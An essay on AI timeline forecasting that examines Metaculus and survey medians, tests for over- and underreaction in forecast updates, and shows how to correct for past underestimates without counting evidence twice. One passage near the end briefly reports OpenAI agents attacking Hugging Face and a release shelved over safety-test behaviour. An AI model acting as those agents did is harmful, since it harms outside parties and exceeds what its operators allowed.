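Some readers thought Eliezer Yudkowsky broke his own theorem, conservation of expected evidence, when he said that almost any fact would move him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* argues that the remark applies the theorem. If almost every possible finding would raise a forecaster's probability for a claim, then her current probability is lower than the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, and she should raise it now. A commenter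 objected that a few rare findings could lower the probability by enough to balance the rest. So she also has to consider how far those findings would move her.

The post acknowledges that it lacks a realistic example, and another commenter offered the planning fallacy. People schedule a project as if it will go smoothly, although they would say, if asked, that something will probably go wrong. They can't predict which problem will occur, but nearly all of them would make the project longer, so the schedule should allow for a delay from the start. Yudkowsky's argument applies the same reasoning to unknown discoveries, which make AI arrive sooner.

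But AI has unknown problems as well as unknown discoveries. A forecaster who learns in detail why robots struggle to fold laundry, or why programmers release so little of the code that AI writes for them, will often move her date later. Probability theory can't settle how the two kinds of surprise balance out.

The Open Philanthropy character points out that Cotra's report also allowed for more efficient methods, assuming that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that researchers would switch to another approach altogether, not just do the same thing more efficiently. If he is right, the report's assumed rate was too low, but that is a claim about the history of computing, not about whether the forecast was coherent.

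The dialogue also contains evidence that such errors can run in either direction. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010, which was much too early. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human control was 2020. The character representing Open Philanthropy objects that someone applying Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1988 would have told Moravec that 2010 was too late.

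Opinion has since moved in Yudkowsky's direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The post also describes the Bio Anchors report as right about most of the points its contemporaries disputed, including that larger models would keep getting better. The shift in opinion supports the claim that the report's 2050 median would move earlier, but it does not yet support the claim that 2050 was too late.

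### When other people's forecasts drift

A forecaster who expects their own probability to rise is contradicting themselves, but they can consistently expect someone else's to rise. The other person may be slow to update, or may not yet have seen something the forecaster already knows. This prediction can also be false, so it needs evidence.

In the spring of 2022, the Metaculus median date for a weak form of AGI moved closer by several years. Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better reasoner means "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered what Metaculus users would say if asked to predict what their own forecast would be in three years. A few weeks later, the median moved closer by a similar amount after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't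 updated on Gato's release at all.

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky had given no forecast that anyone could score. Jotto999 asks for forecasts that are registered in advance, state probabilities, have clear outcomes, and are numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had said that he avoided naming years, partly because he feared stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, though he conceded that his behavior implied a median well before 2050. In a reply to the post, he counted his question about Metaculus as a successful prediction, because it implied that the forecast there would move again within three years and it did so within a month.

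Another commenter was unimpressed. He gave an 80% chance that Metaculus's median for general AI would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later in the same period. Both shifts happened within months. When a forecast fluctuates a lot, it is easy to predict that it will move in either direction at some point.

People also disagree about whether forecasters reacted slowly to Gato. Kokotajlo, commenting under the post, thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, explained why he moved his own date from 2034 to 2026. The question required one system to do both language tasks and game playing. He had never doubted that AI would be able to do each of them, but he hadn't been sure that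 anyone would bother to combine them until Gato did. For at least this forecaster, the shift that Yudkowsky saw as a slow reaction to AI progress was a quick reaction to news about the question's specific requirements.

Being ahead of the crowd is weak evidence of being better than the crowd. Lewis illustrates this with ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd rises toward his forecast, so he can say that people came round to his view nine times out of ten. But his Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because he did so much worse than the crowd on the one event that didn't happen that it outweighed his advantage on the other nine.

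### The record of changing timelines

If forecasters are too slow to shorten their timelines, past moves toward earlier dates should predict further ones. The Metaculus median for general AI is the longest record available for testing this.

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| July 2022 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | July 2043 |
| Some time later | March 2038 |
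| Early 2025 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |

The median has moved about 37 years earlier since 2020, with nearly all of that change before July 2022. Someone who noticed the trend then and moved her own date well before 2036 would have seen the crowd's median rise by seven years within two months. Between July 2022 and February 2026, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the median fell by only about three years, though measured from September 2022 it fell by ten. Only one of the last four moves in the table went in the same direction as the move before it, but these readings are irregular, and people picked some of them to show how unstable the median is.

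The bound on medians gives a rough idea of how surprising the fall since 2020 was. If the crowd were one person with a median wait of 50 years and the running example's spread, that person would in 2020 have given about a 5% chance to AGI by 2031. The chance of their median ever falling to 2031 should then have been at most 10%. With the wider spread of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the limit is about 28%. This is some evidence that the 2020 forecast was too late by the crowd's own later standards, but it is only one case, and the people answering in 2025 were not the same people.

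Individuals' forecasts avoid that problem, because the same person makes them each time. In 2023 and 2024, most of the prominent forecasters who gave dates more than once moved them earlier. In 2025 most moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, though Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who revised a forecast moved it earlier. They define AGI in different ways, and some have changed their definitions, so only the direction of their moves is comparable.

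Extrapolating the last move would have failed at both turning points. In late 2024 it would have suggested shorter timelines just before most of the group lengthened theirs, and in late 2025 it would have suggested longer timelines just before they shortened them. Someone who extended the trend in Kokotajlo's dates at the end of 2025 would have put the full automation of coding in the 2030s, a few months before he moved his date earlier.

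The group's moves are also related. Its members read the same reports and one another's posts, so the shift of early 2026 is closer to one observation than to a dozen. The survey medians have moved earlier three times in a row, which is a longer run but has the same weakness. Even if each move were an independent coin toss, a group with coherent forecasts would move in the same direction all three times one time in four.

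This evidence only weakly supports the premise that today's forecasts will drift earlier. Forecasts have clearly moved earlier overall since 2020, but since 2022 they have made large moves in both directions. This looks more like forecasters reacting strongly to the latest events than updating too slowly.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that can distinguish these two faults. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), they compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much more certain she becomes. If her probability changes from *p* to *q*, then

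- movement is (*q* − *p*)²
- uncertainty falls from *p*(1 − *p*) to *q*(1 − *q*)

Uncertainty is largest, at 0.25, when her forecast is 50%, and zero when she is sure either way. For a coherent forecaster, the total movement and the total fall in uncertainty are equal on average. This is because, for any single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). Conservation of expected evidence makes the average of *q* − *p* zero, so the whole expression also averages zero.

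The example forecast, which moves from 30% to either 36% or 6%, passes the test. Its expected movement is 0.8 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0144, and its uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.21 to 0.1956. The test therefore doesn't penalize a forecaster merely because others could guess which way her forecast would move.

A forecaster who starts at 30% has uncertainty of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), so the squares of her changes should add up to 0.21 on average by the time she knows the answer. If she rises from 30% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, they add up to only 0.007. If her forecasts usually look like that, she is reacting too slowly and should move further each time. If she makes six moves back and forth between 30% and 50%, the squares add up to 0.24, though she is no nearer to an answer. If she usually does this, she is overreacting and should move less.

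The Metaculus swing of 2022 looks like overreaction. The median moved from June 2036 to July 2043. With the running example's spread, that lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 from 62% to 44%. The movement (the squared change in probability) is 0.032, about a seventh of the total a coherent forecaster would expect before the question was settled. The swing took two months, and the crowd's uncertainty rose slightly over that time.

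One swing doesn't prove much, because the equality holds only on average over many questions. For the event with a 5% yearly chance, nothing happens for ten years in 60% of cases. In those cases the movement totals about 0.017 while the uncertainty falls by 0.24, so a perfectly coherent forecaster appears to update far too slowly. The other 40% of cases each contain one big jump, which raises the average movement to match the average fall in uncertainty. There are very few independent questions about long-range AI timelines, and most published forecasts are medians that have to be converted into probabilities by assuming a spread. The test would be more useful on a forecaster's old milestones, if she recorded her probability for each one several times before it resolved.

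### The dispute over updating "all the way"

Some people say that someone whose probability for an event has crept upward for years should notice the trend and "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that this misreads the theorem. Suppose someone believes that either AI will cause a catastrophe or researchers will find a way to prevent it at some random moment. Each year without a solution raises her probability of catastrophe a little, and a solution would lower it a great deal. She should expect her probability to climb slowly until a solution is found, and raising it all the way now would ignore the chance of finding one.

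The post accepts that the advice is sometimes right. Someone who believes that AI can't become dangerous until it overcomes one particular obstacle ought to change her mind completely if it does, rather than retreat step by step to a new obstacle. Similarly, if a forecaster has said for years that AGI is far off because AI can't do mathematical research, the mathematics AI now does calls for more than a small revision unless she has another reason for a late date.

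One commenter under the post described a different way a trend can be a mistake. Suppose several people announce, one after another, that they now believe something. Each announcement is a reason to believe it slightly more, but if the same evidence convinced them all, the listener will count that evidence many times. Her probability rises steadily, as it would if she were updating too slowly, but it is already too high. She should lower it rather than extend the trend, which would make her error worse. This may well describe somebody who shortened her timeline each time another forecaster did so in early 2026.

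Another commenter thought that nobody can know what "all the way" means until the updates have stopped. Carlsmith's bound helps a little by showing how unlikely a given endpoint should have seemed, but it doesn't identify the endpoint.

A third commenter reported that his median had moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, and that most of his large revisions had been toward earlier dates. He had at first accepted the dates from surveys and Metaculus, then formed his own views. Until GPT-2 and GPT-3, he had also given about a 30% chance that making models larger would stop improving them. Minerva's success at mathematics was the last sign he had been waiting for before taking short timelines seriously. These one-time changes explain why his timeline shortened for several years, but he has no reason to expect the next revision to go the same way.

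## Applying the correction without counting evidence twice

In the summer of 2022, the AI Impacts panel expected HLMI around 2060, a wait of about 37 years. Dividing that wait by a speed factor of 1.5 gives 25 years, or about 2047. The 2023 panel's uncorrected median was 2047. Applying the factor again to the 2023 panel's 24-year wait would give late 2039, and applying it to the 2024 panel's 18-year wait would give the end of 2036. Each division would largely correct for the same surprise, the arrival of ChatGPT.

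The correction is meant for forecasts that don't already account for past underestimates. The 2022 forecast didn't, but the later two may. We can't tell from the dates alone, because ChatGPT showed respondents both how far AI had come and that they had been expecting progress to be too slow. If they adjusted only for how far AI had come, they may still be underestimating how fast it will progress from there.

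### Has the forecast absorbed the misses?

The date the forecaster answered is the easiest thing to check, because they cannot have adjusted for misses that came later. The running example's median dates from December 2024, before the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and the jump to 94% on FrontierMath. Someone who adopts that median in December 2026 is using a two-year-old forecast.

A speed factor applies to the whole wait from the date of the forecast, not just to the years that remain. The 2016 panel's median for HLMI was 2061, 45 years away. Dividing all 45 years by 1.5 moves the median to 2046, while dividing only the years left as of December 2026 moves it to about 2050. For a two-year-old forecast, the difference is less than a year.

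A forecaster may also have revised by too little, as the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. You can check this by looking at the short-range forecasts that the same people have made since their last big revision. The LEAP panel still underestimates progress, and not only on task length, where Mythos almost reached the year-end forecast by May. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

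AI Digest's readers got their benchmark forecasts for 2025 about right, so moving their 2030 date for HLMI earlier because of benchmark misses would correct an error they didn't make. Their revenue forecasts were too low, which might justify a small shift. Todd says that he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward, so his misses from August 2025 are probably a poor guide to his current forecasts.

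The last check is whether the forecaster's method already uses observed trends. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from his estimate that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He assumes that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers once the speedup reaches 20-fold. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. His starting point and doubling time already reflect the recent surprises, so dividing the 21 months by a factor estimated from coding benchmarks would count those surprises again.

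A forecast that extends a trend can still be too late if the trend is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compares how well they predict data held back from the fit. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. A straight line through the whole history would therefore give dates that are too late, and a forecaster who used one would still need to correct them. If she fitted only the faster recent period, she probably wouldn't.

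### The running example completed

Suppose that the forecaster in the running example settled on her 16-year median before she graded her old milestones, and that she didn't extrapolate any trend. Her forecast has then absorbed none of the misses, and she can apply the whole shift of 0.12, which is the estimated bias of 0.24 multiplied by a transfer weight of 0.5. Her new median wait is 16/*e*^0.12, or 14.2 years. The probability of arrival within *t* years becomes

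Φ((ln(*t*/16) + 0.12)/0.91)

For a ten-year horizon, ln(10/16) is −0.47. Adding 0.12 gives −0.35, dividing by 0.91 gives −0.38, and Φ(−0.38) is about 0.35. The other rows of the table use the same formula with different shifts.

| Treatment | Log shift | Median wait (years) | Median date | Arrival within ten years | Wait to 10% date (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 0 | 16 | end of 2042 | 30% | 5.0 |
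| Raw factor of 1.5 applied in full | 0.40 | 10.7 | 2037 | 47% | 3.3 |
| Shrunken, carried over in full | 0.24 | 12.6 | 2039 | 40% | 3.9 |
| Shrunken, half transferred | 0.12 | 14.2 | early 2041 | 35% | 4.4 |
| Half transferred, half already absorbed | 0.06 | 15.1 | early 2042 | 33% | 4.7 |
| Already absorbed | 0 | 16 | end of 2042 | 30% | 5.0 |

The raw factor raises her ten-year probability by 17 percentage points, but shrinkage and the transfer weight reduce the increase to five. If she can't decide whether her forecast already accounts for the past misses, she can average the corrected and uncorrected probabilities. Weighting them equally gives about 33%.

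She is also unsure of the shift, which has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so her spread grows from 0.91 to √(0.91² + 0.18²), or 0.93. The ten-year probability, Φ(−0.35/0.93), is still 35%. Even if the shift were three times as uncertain, the probability would be only 37%, because she was already far more uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive than about the size of her bias.

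### Recognizing mistakes in the result

If every date in the corrected forecast has moved by the same number of years, the forecaster subtracted when she should have divided. With the raw factor, the median moves 5.3 years earlier. Subtracting 5.3 years from the 10% date, which is five years away, would put it in the past.

If the forecaster moves her median but not her 10% date, the forecast won't change for someone preparing for an early arrival. The same evidence should also bring the 10% date forward, from 5.0 years away to 4.4.

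She shifted her median and left the spread unchanged, which assumes that the speed factor is known exactly and that her misses show only that her forecasts were too late. The first assumption makes little difference here, since allowing for uncertainty in the speed factor should widen the spread only from 0.91 to 0.93. The second can matter more. If the misses show that her ranges were also too narrow, she might adopt the much wider spread of the 2023 AI Impacts panel. Widening alone brings her ten-year probability to 37%, which is higher than the correction alone gives, and doing both brings it to 40%.

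Applying the correction at every revision distorts the forecast most. A forecaster who revises every quarter and takes off 0.12 each time will have shifted her forecast by 0.48 after a year. Her median wait will have fallen to 9.9 years and her ten-year probability will have risen to about 50%, even if she learned nothing new. A date that moves earlier in quarters when she can't name any new evidence is a sign of this error. She can avoid it by keeping her uncorrected forecast, revising that one when new evidence arrives, and recalculating the correction from it each time. Once the uncorrected forecast accounts for the past underestimates, the correction should shrink.

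A forecaster can also count a single event twice within one revision. Suppose she moves her forecast earlier because AI won gold at the Olympiad, and the Olympiad is also on the list of misses she uses to calculate her correction. The medal has then moved her date twice. She can check for this by removing the Olympiad from the list and recalculating. If the forecast changes even though she had already given the medal its full weight as evidence, she counted it twice.

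### What forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

The forecasters who published their reasons in 2026 mostly cited new evidence. Few of them applied a general correction for their track records, and the clearest such corrections moved forecasts later.

Many had lengthened their timelines during 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls the reasons people gave that October. Reasoning models seemed not to generalize as well as people had hoped, AI agents were too unreliable to use, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop although it was in line with the trend. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video explaining the longer timelines, but by the time he published it, Claude Opus 4.5 had come out and opinion had reversed. As far as he could tell, companies had used more data and computing power, and nobody had made progress on the obstacles people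 had worried about, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job.

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated that AI as powerful as Anthropic was predicting for early 2027 had only about a 6% chance of arriving by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, he forecast a different milestone. He raised his probability that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

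Greenblatt's main evidence was new. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both far exceeded his expectations, but he says this alone gave him little reason to change his mind, since some models will always be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations even after he had adjusted them for Opus 4.5, which in effect showed that his newest short-range forecasts were still too late. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

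Part of Greenblatt's revision corrected a specific past error. He had thought AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's suite if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He now thinks the ratio is around 20. He changed his forecasts most for tasks of this kind, and made a smaller change to his forecast for automating research, most of which is harder to check. But he also writes, "I just update based on 'things have gone faster than I expected'", which is closer to a general correction.

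He expected faster progress during 2026 because useful AI speeds up AI research, but he warned against counting this as a further reason for an earlier date. He had always assumed that progress would accelerate as automation got closer, and said "this was already priced into my timelines". Task lengths also began to grow faster than exponentially sooner than he had expected. But he said his timeline would have shortened even if this had happened exactly on schedule, so a shorter timeline isn't proof of an earlier mistake. Slow scenarios account for much of the timeline's length, and each confirmed step makes some of them less likely.

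Ajeya Cotra revised her near-term forecast but not her long-range one. In January 2026, the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours. Cotra expected that length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised it a little in case the faster recent pace continued. At that recent pace, which Wiblin put at a doubling every four months, the length would have reached 40 hours after a year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

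Her probability that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 stayed at 10%. Other forecasters had told her in the meantime that this was too high, so the new evidence may have stopped her from lowering it. She thought research needs judgment and creativity that AI still lacked, and that full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

In August, Cotra revisited ten other predictions from January in Planned Obsolescence. She had given five tasks an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20% chance. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for extreme outcomes. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and this is a reason to use a low transfer weight.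 Her estimate of the speed is also uncertain, because it rests on about one more success than expected, which could easily be chance. The ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. Four had happened by then, if we count a visual novel that AI could probably produce and a mathematics paper that she thinks AI has managed "in spirit".

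The AI Futures Project also relied mainly on new evidence in April. Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project cited newly tested models and METR's improved measurements, which led both forecasters to shorten their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his estimates of both how fast AI was progressing and how far it had to go. This is legitimate if the model provided separate evidence for each change, but that should be checked.

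These spring revisions were about as large as the raw correction in the running example. Kokotajlo's wait fell from roughly 3.6 years to 2.25, a factor of 1.6, and Lifland's fell by a factor of about 1.4. Greenblatt's change is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 if his forecast has the same spread as the running example. Applying a speed factor of 1.5 to any of these forecasts now would roughly repeat a revision its author has already made.

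By contrast, when the group explicitly corrected for its track record, it had mostly moved dates later, as when it first rescaled the *AI 2027* scenario and when Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model. In August, Kokotajlo treated the agreement among his three extrapolation methods as a reason for more confidence. But he had guessed the inputs, and the group acknowledges that the forecasters may have chosen them with a subconscious bias toward their existing views. If so, the agreement partly reflects his earlier opinion.

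In November, METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much larger change. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median for an AI that could replace human researchers had moved from about 2030 to 2027. To correct for their miss, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched the speedup they had inferred from the report. The median date among those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth since May looked less steep than in many of the other runs.

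Filtering uses each observation once, and it shows how much the forecast depends on including the less striking ones. If the group had then divided the result by a speed factor to account for its surprise, it would have counted the METR report twice. Several of the group's other methods start from the same report or from Anthropic's data, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

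### Conditions that differ from the record

Forecasters made most of the recorded misses while AI companies were developing and releasing models about as fast as they could. In 2026 some companies held back. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior in safety tests. These interruptions were short, and by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

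A pause of a few weeks would hardly change a forecast with a 14-year median, but a longer slowdown would. If restrictions remove one year's worth of progress from the next ten, the forecaster's corrected probability falls from 35% to 31%, which removes most of the correction. A 25% chance of losing five years' worth would instead lower it to about 29%, slightly below her uncorrected probability. Such a slowdown is still only a proposal. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing AI development, which sets out what legislation should contain.

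A forecaster therefore has to know whether the forecast she is correcting allows for slowdowns. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have given dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admit that their earlier practice was unclear and that some of them were already assuming this. Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action but include ordinary regulation. Survey respondents may have made any assumption about slowdowns, so comparing either set of forecasts with a survey median can produce a difference unrelated to the pace of AI.

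Delayed releases also distort the record. If a company trains a model and keeps it private, it has reached a capability that outsiders can't measure. Forecasts of public benchmark scores would then look too early even if AI inside the companies advanced on schedule. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish their base models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which would help forecasters tell delayed releases from slow progress.

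Computing power may also grow more slowly. According to Wiblin, the computing power available for AI has been tripling every year, but the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The cost of computing had fallen by around 30% a year over the past decade, yet the rent for an Nvidia chip from 2022 has risen by half since December 2025. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years because of production limits or weaker investment, and he sees early signs of a memory chip shortage. A lack of electricity for data centers would also slow growth.

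Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power, and growth in computing power slows from tripling to doubling each year. On a logarithmic scale, doubling is 63% as much growth as tripling, so overall progress would run at about 82% of its former pace. That is a log shift of −0.20, which outweighs the correction of 0.12 and would leave the forecaster with a median wait of about 17 years. But she should subtract the 0.20 only if her original forecast assumed that the tripling would continue. Many forecasters have long timelines partly because they already expect such a slowdown, and subtracting for it again would count it twice and make their forecasts too long.

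Some conditions have changed in ways that favor faster progress. Forecasters made their earlier underestimates when AI contributed little to AI research, so if METR is right about Anthropic, a speed factor estimated from those years could be too small. Again, only forecasts that left out this acceleration should be adjusted for it.

New forecast errors may also be harder to measure. METR's suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 12-hour estimate for that model has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to reveal a forecast error of 1.5 times, so forecasters will need harder tests or a different measure to check whether they are still underestimating progress.
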